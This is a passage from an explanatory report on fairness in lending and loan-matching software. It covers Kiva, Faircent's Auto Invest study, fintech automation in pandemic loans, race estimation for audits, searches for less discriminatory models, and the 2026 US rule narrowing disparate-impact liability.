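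On a commercial site, part of the cost of re-ranking doesn't depend on historical clicks. In the earlier $5,000 example, putting the cheaper loan first reduced the site's expected revenue from the top position by more than half. Better data on what borrowers like could change the estimated chance that they apply, but the gap between the two lenders' commissions would remain.

### Kiva since the test

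According to Smith and colleagues, Kiva used to order all but one of its rows by popularity, but by 2023 it was ordering most of them by each lender's history. This may have helped unusual loans reach the lenders who like them, but it may also have made it harder for lenders to come across anything unfamiliar. The software still chose the same set of rows for everyone.

No further live test of fairness on Kiva is known. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues report that the site encourages lenders to vary their loans by featuring some of them and by rating their likely economic or community benefit, but give no figures on whether this works. Their next step is a dashboard that would let employees track several measures of fairness at once. One employee in their workshops proposed an experiment in which Kiva would set a weight for each factor, then adjust one and see what happened to the rest. Kiva's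 (2025) list of its staff's favourite projects of the year, published in December, includes a new dashboard for lenders, but this one shows them their own impact.

It isn't clear whether the Spotlight row still runs. The layout software ranks rows by basket additions and has no fairness goal, so the row would lose its place if lenders grew tired of it. In September 2026, Kiva's *Make a loan, change a life*, its home page, opened with loans under the heading "Almost there! Fund the last few dollars they need". These are mostly the opposite of the loans the Spotlight row was for. (The heading was generous to at least one of them, a $200 loan to a shopkeeper in Uganda that still needed $150.)

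### Profit-seeking platforms

No comparable live test by a profit-seeking credit platform appears to have been made public either. Such companies do run live tests of their recommendations, but the test in which a lender chose credit limits and interest rates for each user reported profitability, not who gained access to credit. Burke and colleagues say that organisations are generally reluctant to publicise fairness problems in their products, and that regulation can make companies defensive about the subject, while Kiva's interest in fairness comes from its own mission.

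The closest recent work from a large company has not been put into practice. *Yielding Fairness* (Tavory, Bar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta, studies software that decides which accounts or payments to block, and names lending as another use. The software ranks people by expected value per dollar of expected loss. If two customers are equally risky, it first blocks the one who brings in less revenue. Small borrowers face the same disadvantage when a lender filters by profit.

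The researchers treat a block as contested if another accepted rule, such as one based only on expected harm, would have let the person through with the same loss of revenue. They then reduce the chance of every contested block by the same proportion. To offset the resulting losses, they block more people whom all the rules would reject. Suppose one group has 40 contested blocks and another has 10. Halving both leaves 20 and 5, so the gap shrinks from 30 to 15 without levelling down, meaning that neither group does worse.

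On ten public datasets, the method removed about 48% of the contested blocks and kept 94.6% of the original loss prevention on average. Methods that aimed directly at a group goal each made things worse for at least one group on new data. But the method met its targets for both objections and loss prevention in only 57 of 240 tests. All the tests used stored records, so they can't show how customers would respond to the change.

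## When software chooses borrowers in place of people

Kiva's Spotlight row moved neglected loans to a better place on the page, but lenders still chose among them, and Kiva lenders tend to favour people in countries near or culturally similar to their own. On some platforms, software picks the borrowers a lender will fund. Banks do something similar when a program processes applications that staff used to handle.

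Replacing a person with software can change three things at once. It can remove the person's prejudices, make each loan cheaper to process, and bring in different rules about who qualifies. Suppose 1,000 people from a neglected group ask a bank for loans. The bank finds 300 of the requests too small to process by hand, its staff reject 5% of the rest out of prejudice, and its credit rule excludes 40% of those who remain. (All the numbers are invented.)

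| What the bank changes | Requests it considers | Rejected out of prejudice | Refused under the credit rule | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 700 | 35 | 266 | 399 |
| Removes prejudice | 700 | 0 | 280 | 420 |
| Also processes small loans cheaply | 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 600 |
| Also adopts a stricter rule that refuses 60% | 1,000 | 0 | 600 | 400 |

Automation would seem to have had no effect if one compared only the first and last rows. To learn how software affects access, researchers need settings where at least one of the three stays fixed.

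### Automatic matches on Faircent

Faircent is an Indian platform on which individuals lend money to strangers. It screens applicants, sets each loan's interest rate and shows lenders the borrowers who pass. Lenders decide only whom to fund and how much to contribute, up to 20% of any one loan. In the second half of 2018, Faircent added a tool, Auto Invest, that proposes borrowers. A lender who turns it on first chooses how much money to commit and how to divide it among low-, medium- and high-risk loans.

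The screening and prices are the same whether the lender or the software chooses the borrower, so comparing their choices comes close to isolating the lender's own preferences. D'Acunto, Ghosh and Rossi (2023), in *How costly are cultural biases?*, compared the same lenders before and after they turned the software on. When lenders chose alone, they were more likely to pick borrowers from groups they favoured. Those loans had defaults 8% higher and returns 7.3 percentage points lower.

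According to the working paper behind the article, *How Costly Are Cultural Biases?* by D'Acunto, Jain and colleagues (2022), the tool proposed the borrowers in each risk band whose loans were closest to full funding. D'Acunto, Ghosh and Rossi's slides for the paper instead describe the matching as almost random, by order of arrival. The difference could matter because other lenders have already chosen the nearly full loans, so a tool that favours such loans could pass on those lenders' prejudices. It doesn't seem to have done so, because after lenders turned it on, the religious mix of their borrowers matched that of everyone seeking a loan on the site.

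Lenders could see borrowers' surnames, which usually reveal whether someone is Hindu or Muslim. The working paper covers 2,818 lenders and 113,283 contributions to loans between January 2018 and March 2020. Muslims were 13% of borrowers. Before using the tool that chose borrowers for them, Hindu lenders made 12% of their loans to Muslims and Muslim lenders made 18%. Afterwards, both groups made 13%. A change in the quality of Muslim borrowers can't explain the result, because the share rose for Hindu lenders and fell for Muslim lenders.

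The largest shift was among Muslim lenders, but they were only 1% of the sample. The change that helped Muslim borrowers was among Hindu lenders, who raised the share of their loan offers going to Muslims from 12% to 13%. The average lender made 40 offers before turning on the tool and 40 afterwards, so a typical Hindu lender went from 4.8 Muslim borrowers to 5.2.

Lenders also discriminated by caste. Shudras, the lowest of the four main Hindu castes, received 31% of loans both before and after lenders adopted the tool, which was also their share of borrowers. But lenders can't always infer caste from a surname, a place and a job. When the researchers counted only borrowers whose caste was easy to recognise, the Shudra share before adoption was just 17%. After adoption it no longer depended on how recognisable people were. The regressions, which adjust for the loan's size, length and interest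 rate, show a much smaller effect. For all borrowers together, the tool raised the chance that a loan went to a Shudra by 1.1 percentage points. (Dalits, who fall outside the four castes and face even harsher discrimination, were too few on the platform to study.)

### What the 8% and the 7.3 points measure

The working paper reports the same 8% and 7.3-point figures as the published article and shows where they come from. The 8% is a relative increase in defaults, as loans to a lender's own religious group were about 2.4 percentage points more likely to default, against an average default rate of 29%. The 7.3 points is how much the average lender's total return rose after adopting the tool in the caste sample. In the sample that compares Hindus and Muslims, the rise was 4.5 points.

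Nearly all of the improvement came from loans to favoured borrowers. Hindu lenders earned 4.3 points more on loans to Hindus after adopting the tool, while their return on loans to Muslims hardly changed. When choosing alone, they had accepted very risky Hindu borrowers and been more selective with Muslims. D'Acunto and colleagues checked this by adjusting for each loan's interest rate, length and size. Without the adjustment, default rates after adoption fell by 11.2 points on loans to Hindus and 7.3 points on loans to Muslims. With it, both fell by about seven points.

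The comparison over time is less reliable than the comparison between groups. The default figures cover only loans that had closed by March 2020. A typical loan ran for two years, so many loans from the later period were counted only if the borrower had repaid early or defaulted. Faircent also let lenders choose when to adopt the tool instead of assigning it at random.

The benefit to borrowers is less clear. Lenders had passed over Muslim and Shudra applicants who were better risks than the people they funded, and some of those applicants never got their loans. The tool redirected money towards such applicants and away from the riskiest members of favoured groups. But the study measures the make-up of lenders' portfolios, and doesn't show how many more Muslims or Shudras got a loan. Faircent sets loan prices, so the tool didn't improve them. It also couldn't help people whom the platform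 had screened out or who lacked the bank account required to apply.

### Mistaken beliefs or dislike

A lender might favour a group because its members repay more often, because the lender wrongly believes they do, or because the lender prefers them to other people. The Faircent study can test these explanations because each predicts different behaviour.

Lenders earned less when they chose borrowers themselves than when the tool chose, which counts strongly against the explanation that they judged the groups correctly. They also rarely rejected the tool's suggestions and searched for replacements. Auto Invest allowed this, and lenders willing to accept lower returns to avoid a group they disliked should have done it. D'Acunto and colleagues conclude that mistaken beliefs fit the evidence better than a conscious taste for discrimination. Shudra lenders avoided Shudra borrowers even more than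 other lenders did, which an absorbed stereotype explains more easily than dislike of their own group. Lenders who discriminated more were no less likely to adopt the tool, although it ignored religion and caste.

A site can correct lenders' mistaken beliefs by showing them repayment figures for different groups, but this wouldn't change the mind of someone who knows the figures and still prefers not to lend to Muslims.

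However, the evidence from overrides is weaker than it seems. In a conference discussion of the paper, Kabir (2023), in *How Costly Are Cultural Biases?*, suggested that lenders may have kept the tool's choices because they were the default. He also asked whether lenders had to approve each match and whether they could see the borrowers' surnames at that point. An earlier draft of the paper, *How Costly Are Cultural Biases?* (D'Acunto, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022), notes that people also rarely change what automated advisers propose for share portfolios or debt repayment. Inertia would explain all of these cases without any change of belief.

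The researchers also couldn't see which individual loans came through the tool. A Hindu lender whose Muslim borrowers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 out of 40 had little reason to object or even notice.

A later finding by India's central bank adds to the doubt. The Reserve Bank of India's *RBI imposes monetary penalty on Fairassets Technologies India Private Limited ('Faircent')* (2025) announced a fine of 4 million rupees for breaches that included paying out loans without the specific approval of individual lenders. If Faircent was already doing this during the study, some lenders may not have overridden a match because nobody asked them. The inspection was in September 2023, more than three years after the study's data end, so it doesn't show that this happened. The central bank also found that Faircent had paid some lenders with other lenders' money, which would distort any measure of returns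 if it was already happening during the study.

Hindu lenders in states with strong support for the Hindu nationalist BJP showed a bias of 9.4 points against Muslims, compared with 3.5 points for Hindu lenders elsewhere. Most borrowers lived in a different state from their lender, so politics where the lender lived could hardly have affected whether they repaid. This makes a cultural cause very likely, but either dislike of Muslims or prejudiced beliefs about them could produce the pattern.

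### Pandemic loans to Black-owned firms

The Paycheck Protection Program, a US emergency programme that began in April 2020, supported about $800 billion in loans to small businesses. Private lenders handled the applications, but the government guaranteed every loan in full, so lenders had no reason to predict default. The programme also fixed the interest rate at 1% and the size of each loan at 2.5 times the firm's monthly payroll.

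Lenders still had to decide whom to serve first. Some received 100 or 1,000 times their normal number of applications, and the first $349 billion in funding ran out in 13 days. For most loans the government paid lenders a 5% fee, which is $50 on a $1,000 loan and $5,000 on a $100,000 loan. A bank that processed applications by hand could earn far more by starting with large loans, for the same reason that an $850 farm loan loses money when processing costs $150.

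In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) examined 4.2 million of these loans. They estimated each owner's race from name and location, and got similar results for owners who had stated their race. Fintech lenders, which operate online and automate most of the process, made 17.4% of the loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned firms. Black-owned firms received 26.5% of fintech loans, compared with 6.2% of loans from the four largest banks and 3.3% from small banks, which automate least.

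Before any adjustment, Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than other firms to get their loan from a fintech lender. Among firms with the same loan size, zip code, industry and legal form, the gap was 12.1 points. Much of the unadjusted gap came from fintech lenders' cheaper processing and wider reach. Their average loan was about $31,000, compared with $88,000 at small banks, and Black-owned firms tend to be smaller.

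### Banks that automated

Fintech lenders differ from banks in many ways, so Howell and colleagues also followed some smaller banks that kept their existing branches and customers but began paying an outside company to process applications by software. The share of these banks' loans going to Black-owned firms started at 4.4% and more than doubled, rising by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that didn't automate.

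Part of the rise came from making smaller loans and reaching more places. When the researchers compared loans of similar size to similar firms, 4.3 of the 6 points remained. They attribute some of this to less prejudice, because software left staff fewer decisions about whose application to handle first. Automation had a larger effect where measures of hostility towards Black people were higher. The effect was about 20% larger for each standard deviation increase in bias on a widely used test of implicit bias.

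D'Acunto and colleagues attribute a similar geographical pattern on Faircent mainly to mistaken beliefs about repayment. That explanation doesn't work well for the American loans, because the guarantee meant that lenders lost nothing if a firm failed. Adjusting for firms' revenue and cash flow didn't change the result, so it probably wasn't caused by banks preferring firms that looked like profitable future customers. Howell and colleagues found no evidence that fraud explained it. Dislike is therefore a better explanation here, although the researchers call their evidence suggestive.

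One of the researchers works for Ocrolus, which automates document processing for lenders and supplied some of the data. Howell was an unpaid contractor there. The paper discloses both facts, and most of its main results are based on public records.

### Getting a loan from anyone

The same firms might have borrowed the money elsewhere, so automation might have changed only who lent it. Howell and colleagues tested this with 278,404 applications to Lendio, a website that forwarded each application to one or two of about 300 lenders. Firms couldn't choose the lender, and Lendio's executives said the choice was random once the site had matched the loan's size, the firm's location and the lender's capacity. The table compares Black-owned firms with similar firms that had the same lenders.

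| Where Lendio sent the application | Chance of a loan from that lender | Chance of no programme loan from anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Fintech lenders only | No difference | 0.6 points higher |
| Conventional lenders only | 3.9 points lower | 5.8 points higher |
| Small banks only | 5.6 points lower | 6.8 points higher |

If Lendio sent 1,000 Black-owned firms' applications to conventional lenders, about 58 more of those firms would end up without a loan than among 1,000 similar firms with other owners. This is the study's strongest evidence that software affected whether firms got loans, not just which lender they got them from.

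Fintech lenders funded 23.9% of the applications that went only to them, while conventional lenders funded 31.6% of theirs. Fintech lenders treated Black-owned firms the same as others, but a firm wouldn't necessarily have had a better chance of a loan with them.

Howell and colleagues cite a study by Chernenko and Scharfstein (2022), which shows that minority-owned restaurants were less likely to get a loan under the programme because fewer of them got one from a bank. Extra lending by fintech firms closed only part of the gap.

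### Credit without a guarantee

By January 2022 the government had forgiven 81% of the pandemic loans, in effect turning them into grants. With an ordinary loan, the lender loses money if the borrower doesn't repay, so even software that ignores race must apply a rule about risk. That rule can exclude the people a prejudiced loan officer would have excluded.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) uses confidential US mortgage data that include the recommendations of automated underwriting systems. These systems don't use race, but they approve minority applicants less often because those applicants tend to have lower credit scores and higher leverage, meaning more debt relative to the home's value or their income. Such risk factors explain most of the racial gap in refusals. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo show that risk factors missing from their data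 account for at least part of the remaining one or two percentage points.

So in this market, removing lenders' prejudice could narrow the gap in refusals by at most one or two points. Most of the gap would remain, because it comes from the lending rule and the unequal finances that the rule measures. Even a rule applied equally to everyone can rely on a credit score that is less accurate for some groups. The six-point rise at the banks that automated their pandemic loans is therefore a poor guide to what the same software would do for ordinary credit. The part of that rise that came from lower processing costs should carry over better, provided the lender expects enough small borrowers to repay.

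The pandemic programme also charged every firm the same interest rate, while small US businesses that borrow from online lenders often find the cost higher than they expected. Outside the programme, a fintech lender could approve Black-owned firms as often as other firms and still charge them more.

An automated rule can also pass a simple fairness check while treating some people much worse. Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Models in Credit*, studied more than 100,000 small loans from an online platform in Spain. They found that scoring models that looked fair on one trait at a time could be less fair to people with particular combinations of traits. Being a single parent or having several children, which researchers rarely check for, could put applicants at a disadvantage.

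Suppose equal numbers of mothers, fathers, childless women and childless men apply for loans, and the software approves 40% of the mothers and childless men and 80% of the fathers and childless women. Women, men, parents and people without children would each have an approval rate of 60%. Separate checks by sex and by parenthood would show no difference, even though the software approved mothers half as often as fathers.

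### Small firms and places with few branches

Online lenders don't need a branch near the borrower, which should help in rural areas. The median lender on the online platform Faircent funded people in 13 Indian states, and more than 90% of lenders funded people in at least five.

The pandemic loans offer some evidence that this reach matters. Howell and colleagues found that automation helped banks lend over a wider area, and that fintech lenders served places where traditional lenders were less present. They also cite Erel and Liebersohn (2020), who found that fintech firms made more of these loans in areas with larger minority populations. Fairlie and Fossen (2021) found that less of the programme's money overall went to such areas. Both findings can be true if online lenders filled only part of the gap that banks left.

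These comparisons group places by race or by banks' presence, not by whether they are rural. A city neighbourhood may have no branch, while a farming town may have a small bank whose staff know everyone. Any benefit of automation to remote farmers is therefore inferred from the evidence on branches. The benefit would be smaller for farmers without the right documents, since lenders in the US programme still had to confirm payroll records and Faircent asked for pay slips or bank transactions. A distant lender with good software would still refuse the Brazilian farmers who couldn't prove a history of production.

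Fintech lenders made smaller loans to small firms in the pandemic programme than small banks did, with a median of about $15,300 compared with $20,800. Among firms that applied through Lendio, those whose applications went only to fintech lenders were borrowing less than half as much, on average, as those whose applications went only to conventional lenders, probably because fintech lenders had told Lendio they would accept smaller loans.

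### Counting referrals and counting loans

Lendio also gives a sense of how many referrals turn into loans. In the table of results, 25% of applications ended in a loan from a lender that Lendio had chosen. About 35% of applicants got a loan from a different lender, and 40% got none. (The paper's text instead describes the 25% as a share of the firms that received loans, which would mean that only about 15% of applications succeeded with a matched lender.)

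At most 25% of the firms that Lendio referred borrowed from a matched lender, so counting referrals would overstate how many loans the site arranged. Counting every firm that eventually got a loan would also overstate it, by including loans that firms found elsewhere. Even the 25% overstates the site's effect, because some of those firms would have found another lender without it. Measuring the effect would require comparing referred firms with similar firms that Lendio didn't refer, and the random choice between lenders doesn't provide that comparison.

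The same caution applies to public matching schemes, such as Britain's scheme for referring small firms rejected by banks to finance platforms, the US Small Business Administration's Lender Match, and India's public loan portals. In all of them, a lender still decides whether to make the loan. Lendio's figures come from a programme in which lenders risked nothing, so a scheme for ordinary loans would probably turn a smaller share of referrals into credit.

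A completed loan can still be a poor result. Suppose a scheme refers 1,000 rejected firms and 50 of them borrow $10,000 each for a year, 20 at 12% and 30 at 45%. The scheme could report $500,000 of new finance, but the 30 expensive loans would cost $135,000 in interest if repaid in a single payment at the end of the year, compared with $36,000 at 12%. The referral would still be worthwhile for any of those 30 firms that could earn more than 45% on the money, but it would only add to the debt of the rest.

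## Auditing credit matching, and what the law requires

An audit that counts referrals or completed loans leaves out everyone who dropped out earlier. Suppose instead that an auditor follows 1,000 rural and 1,000 urban people who all want a loan, from the first offer to the money. (The numbers are invented.)

| Stage | Rural | Urban | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a suitable offer | 600 (60%) | 800 (80%) | 0.75 |
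| Apply, of those who see one | 150 (25%) | 240 (30%) | 0.83 |
| Get approval, of those who apply | 75 (50%) | 144 (60%) | 0.83 |
| End up with a loan, of all 1,000 | 7.5% | 14.4% | 0.52 |

A lender would probably check only its approval rates, where the ratio is 0.83 and passes the four-fifths benchmark. Over the whole chain the ratio is 0.52, which fails. The benchmark is a rule of thumb that treats a group's success rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the best-treated group's. US agencies adopted it for hiring in 1978 and lenders have since taken it up, although no lending statute sets it.

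Because the stage ratios multiply, a three-stage chain could pass with a ratio of exactly 0.80 at every stage and still have an overall ratio of 0.51.

Lenders also ask whether chance could explain a gap. With only 150 rural applicants, the approval gap is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, so a lender could dismiss it as chance. The gap over the whole chain is about five standard errors, which chance can't plausibly explain.

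The table also helps an auditor decide what to fix first. If rural people saw offers as often as urban people and nothing else changed, 100 of them would get loans instead of 75. Equalising approval rates would bring the number to only 90.

The results of an approval audit can improve while borrowers gain nothing. Suppose the lender's staff talk 25 of the rural applicants out of applying, all of whom the lender would have refused. The lender now approves 75 of 125, or 60%, and its approval ratio is a perfect 1, but the same 75 rural people get loans as before.

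### Company records

Internal logs are the richest evidence. They can include each offer's position in the list, the score behind it, the application, the decision and the repayments. Staff can also rerun the software with one detail of a borrower changed, which outsiders can't do as precisely.

But one company rarely has data on every step. The advertising platform records who saw the advertisement, the comparison site records who saw which offers, and the lender records who applied. A bank that promotes its own loans in its own app comes closest to having all the data. In other cases, an auditor would have to match people across companies that have privacy and commercial reasons not to share their data.

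No company's logs contain the starting 1,000 either, because people who never visited the site left no record. The auditor needs a survey or census figures to estimate how many people wanted a loan.

### Testers who pose as borrowers

In a matched-pair test, two people with similar finances but from different groups ask the same lender for the same thing, and each records what happens. For *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024), the CFPB sent Black and White testers, posing as small-business owners, to bank branches in Fairfax County, Virginia, and Nassau County, New York. Staff directed Black testers to products they hadn't asked for, such as business credit cards or loans secured on a home, in 59% of visits, compared with 39% for White testers. Staff encouraged 23% of Black testers and 40% of White testers to apply for a loan.

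An approval audit would miss this, because someone who asks for a loan and is given a credit card form instead doesn't appear among the bank's refused loan applicants.

The analysis depends on the pairs whose members staff treated differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 pairs visit banks and staff treat both testers alike in 30 of them. Staff steer only the Black tester in 15 of the other pairs and only the White tester in five, so they steer Black testers more often by 20 percentage points. If race made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen about 4% of the time. With those 20 pairs spread over many banks, the test can't show which banks discriminate.

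The CFPB warned at the time against applying its findings to the wider market or to particular lenders. It repeated the warning in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that rewrote much of the main US regulation on lending discrimination, after opponents of the rule cited the tests.

Testers normally stop before applying, because lying on a loan application can be a crime. The method therefore covers only the conversation before an application, not approvals or final prices. It also works less well on software that checks credit files, since an invented borrower has no credit file. A site that relies only on what the user types in is easier to test than a bank clerk, because an auditor can submit the same form twice with one answer changed.

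Outsiders can also buy advertisements and record who sees them, which is how researchers tested Meta's delivery system. This method measures only the first row of the table.

| Method | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Internal logs | Ranking, applications, approvals, prices, repayment | People who never arrived, and stages that other companies run |
| Matched pairs | Encouragement, steering, information given | Approvals and final prices |
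| Purchased advertisements | Who sees an offer | Everything after the view |

### Guessing a borrower's race

US lenders generally know applicants' race only for mortgages, where applicants may state it. For other loans they estimate it from surname and address, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The calculation for one group is:

chance of belonging to group = (group's share of people with that surname × share of the whole group living in that neighbourhood) ÷ the same product added up over all groups

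Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. One neighbourhood is home to 3 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 White Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so a resident with that surname has a 67% chance of being Black. In a neighbourhood where the figures are 1 and 4, the chance is 14%. A Black borrower with that surname in the second neighbourhood would probably count as White.

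Random errors in race labels make an approval gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a lender approves 50% of Black applicants and 70% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.71. If a fifth of the people labelled Black are White, and a tenth of those labelled White are Black, the measured approval rates are 54% and 68%. The measured ratio is then 0.79, just below the 0.8 needed to pass.

Errors that aren't random can instead make a disparity look larger than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 Black applicants live in wealthy, mostly White areas, and the method labels them White. The lender approves 80% of those 20 and 50% of the other 80, so its true approval rate for Black applicants is 56%, or 0.80 of the 70% rate for White applicants. Because the method counts the 20 as White, the measured ratio is 0.70. Without applicants' own reports of their race, an auditor can't tell which kind of error is larger.

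Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, note a side effect. Because regulators accepted the method, lenders had less reason to ask borrowers directly. It also does nothing for traits such as disability, which a name and address don't reveal. (Rural residence is much easier, since an address is enough.)

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Until July 2026, the US regulation on credit discrimination set out a three-part test. A neutral rule that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need, and unless the lender couldn't reasonably meet that need as well by less harmful means. The last part is why lenders look for less discriminatory alternatives, which are models that serve the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap. In practice the search runs roughly like this:

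1. Staff review each input and remove protected traits and obvious stand-ins for them.
2. They run the model on past applicants and compare approval rates between groups.
3. If the gap is large, they build other versions by removing an input, changing the model's settings or using another type of model.
4. They discard versions that predict default too much worse than the original.
5. From what remains they pick the version with the smallest gap, and document the choice.

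The fourth step does most of the deciding. In this invented example, AUC measures how accurately each model predicts default.

| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.800 | 0.76 |
| Different type of model | 0.801 | 0.79 |
| Original without length of credit history | 0.797 | 0.81 |
| Original without three inputs | 0.780 | 0.84 |

A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy can switch only to the second model, which still fails the four-fifths benchmark. If it accepts a 1% loss, it can choose the third, which passes. To choose the fourth, it must accept a 2.5% loss.

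Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that lenders should compare types of model before tuning a single type more finely, because the comparison takes few resources and can be done early. They also report that their earlier project, which built fairness into the training of mortgage models, cut racial gaps in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20% without making the models less accurate. These figures are results for models, not counts of people who got loans. Most of the researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns for strong fair-lending rules.

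A search cannot supply information missing from a credit file, and missing information accounted for a large part of the accuracy gap that Blattner and Nelson found in US credit scores.

Comparison sites could run the same kind of search, comparing ranking formulas instead of credit models and measuring lost revenue instead of lost accuracy. The amount of loss they accept would matter even more. In the earlier $5,000 example, putting the cheaper loan first cost the site more than half of its expected revenue from the top position, so a site that accepted at most a 2% loss would never make that change.

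### What lenders do

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders test their models. Everyone they spoke to at an institution subject to fair-lending law described a unit responsible for fair lending, which technology companies in general don't have. Lenders first rate each model by risk. One vendor said that "the closer the model is to the consumer, the higher the fair lending risk". Models that approve or price loans get the fullest tests.

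Beyond that, practice varied widely. Most interviewees who discussed the search for alternatives described "drop-one" analysis, which removes one input at a time and retrains the model. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one that performed within 1–2% of the best. Others tolerated no loss in performance. One vendor had heard modellers argue that "a .000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different", though a change that small is far below the noise in any realistic test sample. Another pointed out that firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they couldn't accept the same loss for fairness. That tolerance would be enough to allow the fairest of the four models in the table.

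One lawyer's firm often skipped the statistical tests for ordinary models built on standard credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change. Another firm compared predicted defaults for each group with that group's past defaults, and rated a model low-risk if it didn't worsen the difference. That approach treats any inequality in the past data as acceptable.

Many lenders keep race data away from the people who build models because they fear that using it would itself be illegal discrimination. Some builders couldn't see the test results either. An engineer described colleagues who learned only that they had to change a model and had to guess how. One institution gave its builders a tool that estimated bias but limited how often they could run it, in case repeated runs indirectly revealed applicants' race.

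The fair-lending team could usually only advise, and executives could decline a fairer model and accept the legal risk. Several interviewees said the work happened because regulators required it, and that they worried more about routine examinations, which take place whether or not anyone has complained, than about lawsuits. Even so, one engineer said many institutions mainly wanted "a credible performance" of a search for fairer models to show the regulator.

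The sample leaves out small lenders and state regulators, and interviewees may have described their employers' work too favourably. Both would tend to make the results look better than they should, so the reported weaknesses are probably more reliable than the reported strengths. The interviews also took place before the 2026 changes to the law.

### Marketing and ranking

Fair-lending programmes cover some marketing. The CFPB lists marketing, underwriting and pricing among the things lenders analyse to avoid liability. But the detailed tests that Black and colleagues describe apply to approval and pricing models, which govern the third row of the table and the terms of the loan.

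Part of the reason is practical. A lender can estimate race for people on a mailing list from their names and addresses, but an advertising platform doesn't give it the names of people who saw an advertisement, let alone of those who didn't. Responsibility is also divided. A lender may never learn how a comparison site ranked its loan, and the site doesn't make the lending decisions that fair-lending examiners mostly look at.

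The law still applies to comparison sites. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, treats companies that regularly refer people to lenders as creditors for its bans on discrimination and on discouraging applicants. In practice, how far the law governs ranking depends on what those two bans cover, and both changed in 2026.

### Disparate impact after July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in any part of a credit transaction, for both business and personal loans. The protected grounds are race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. From 1977, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test".

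The CFPB published its new rule on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. Regulation B now states that the Act doesn't include an effects test. A neutral rule breaks the regulation only if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disfavour people on that basis.

The CFPB argues that the credit statute does not cover disparate impact. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that anti-discrimination laws cover it when their text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. The credit statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits and has no phrase about effects. The bureau also argues that liability for outcomes pushes lenders to consider race so that results even out across groups, which may be unconstitutional, and discourages them from using cheaper or more innovative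 methods, including AI models that could expand credit.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report that said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and named the employment case that established disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, adds in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the employment law in that case also used the words "on the basis of". The dispute therefore depends largely on how much weight judges give to a committee report when the statute doesn't mention effects. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that it does, while the CFPB says the appeals courts either assumed so or gave the question little analysis. According to *CFPB Final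 Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it isn't clear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading.

According to the interviews, lenders mostly responded to the two legal risks by hiding race from model builders and using weak methods, which looks more like caution than the claimed racial balancing. But choosing between two models because one has a smaller racial gap does take race into account, and opponents of disparate impact object to that.

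Intent is a poor test for software because a formula could steer women to worse loans across a whole site without anyone intending it, even if, like the fee-based ranking in the earlier examples, it took no account of the farmer's sex. Under the old text, a claimant could have asked whether another formula would serve the business as well, but under the new one she would have to show that someone chose the formula in order to disadvantage women.

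### Federal enforcement

The rule is part of a wider withdrawal from disparate-impact enforcement. An executive order of April 2025 set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Before changing the regulation, the CFPB announced that it would not base bias examinations or enforcement on statistical evidence alone, a change that Black and colleagues describe as essentially ending its review of disparate impact. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, also places the rule among several moves to curb fair-lending supervision.

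If examinations were the main reason lenders searched for fairer models, many will now search less. Some will continue, because state laws and the Fair Housing Act still apply. Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other home loans under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, even though the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation. For credit cards, car loans and most small-business loans, borrowers who bring a federal disparate-impact claim must now persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

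Several lenders and trade groups asked the bureau to confirm that they could keep estimating race to check their own lending. The bureau declined to put this in the regulation, saying the subject was too detailed. Lenders can probably still audit themselves this way, but without that assurance.

### Systems that act before anyone applies

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects applicants, and someone who never saw an offer isn't an applicant. Regulation B has covered this gap since 1975 by banning lenders from discouraging people from applying. Its official commentary used to extend the ban to "acts or practices", and federal agencies relied on that commentary in cases over redlining, where lenders avoid whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the use of the ban to protect people who hadn't yet applied.

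The new text covers only spoken or written words and images. It applies only if the lender directs them at the people concerned and knows, or has reason to know, that they would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. Encouraging one group no longer counts as discouraging another that didn't get the message. Decisions about where to advertise or open branches aren't discouragement.

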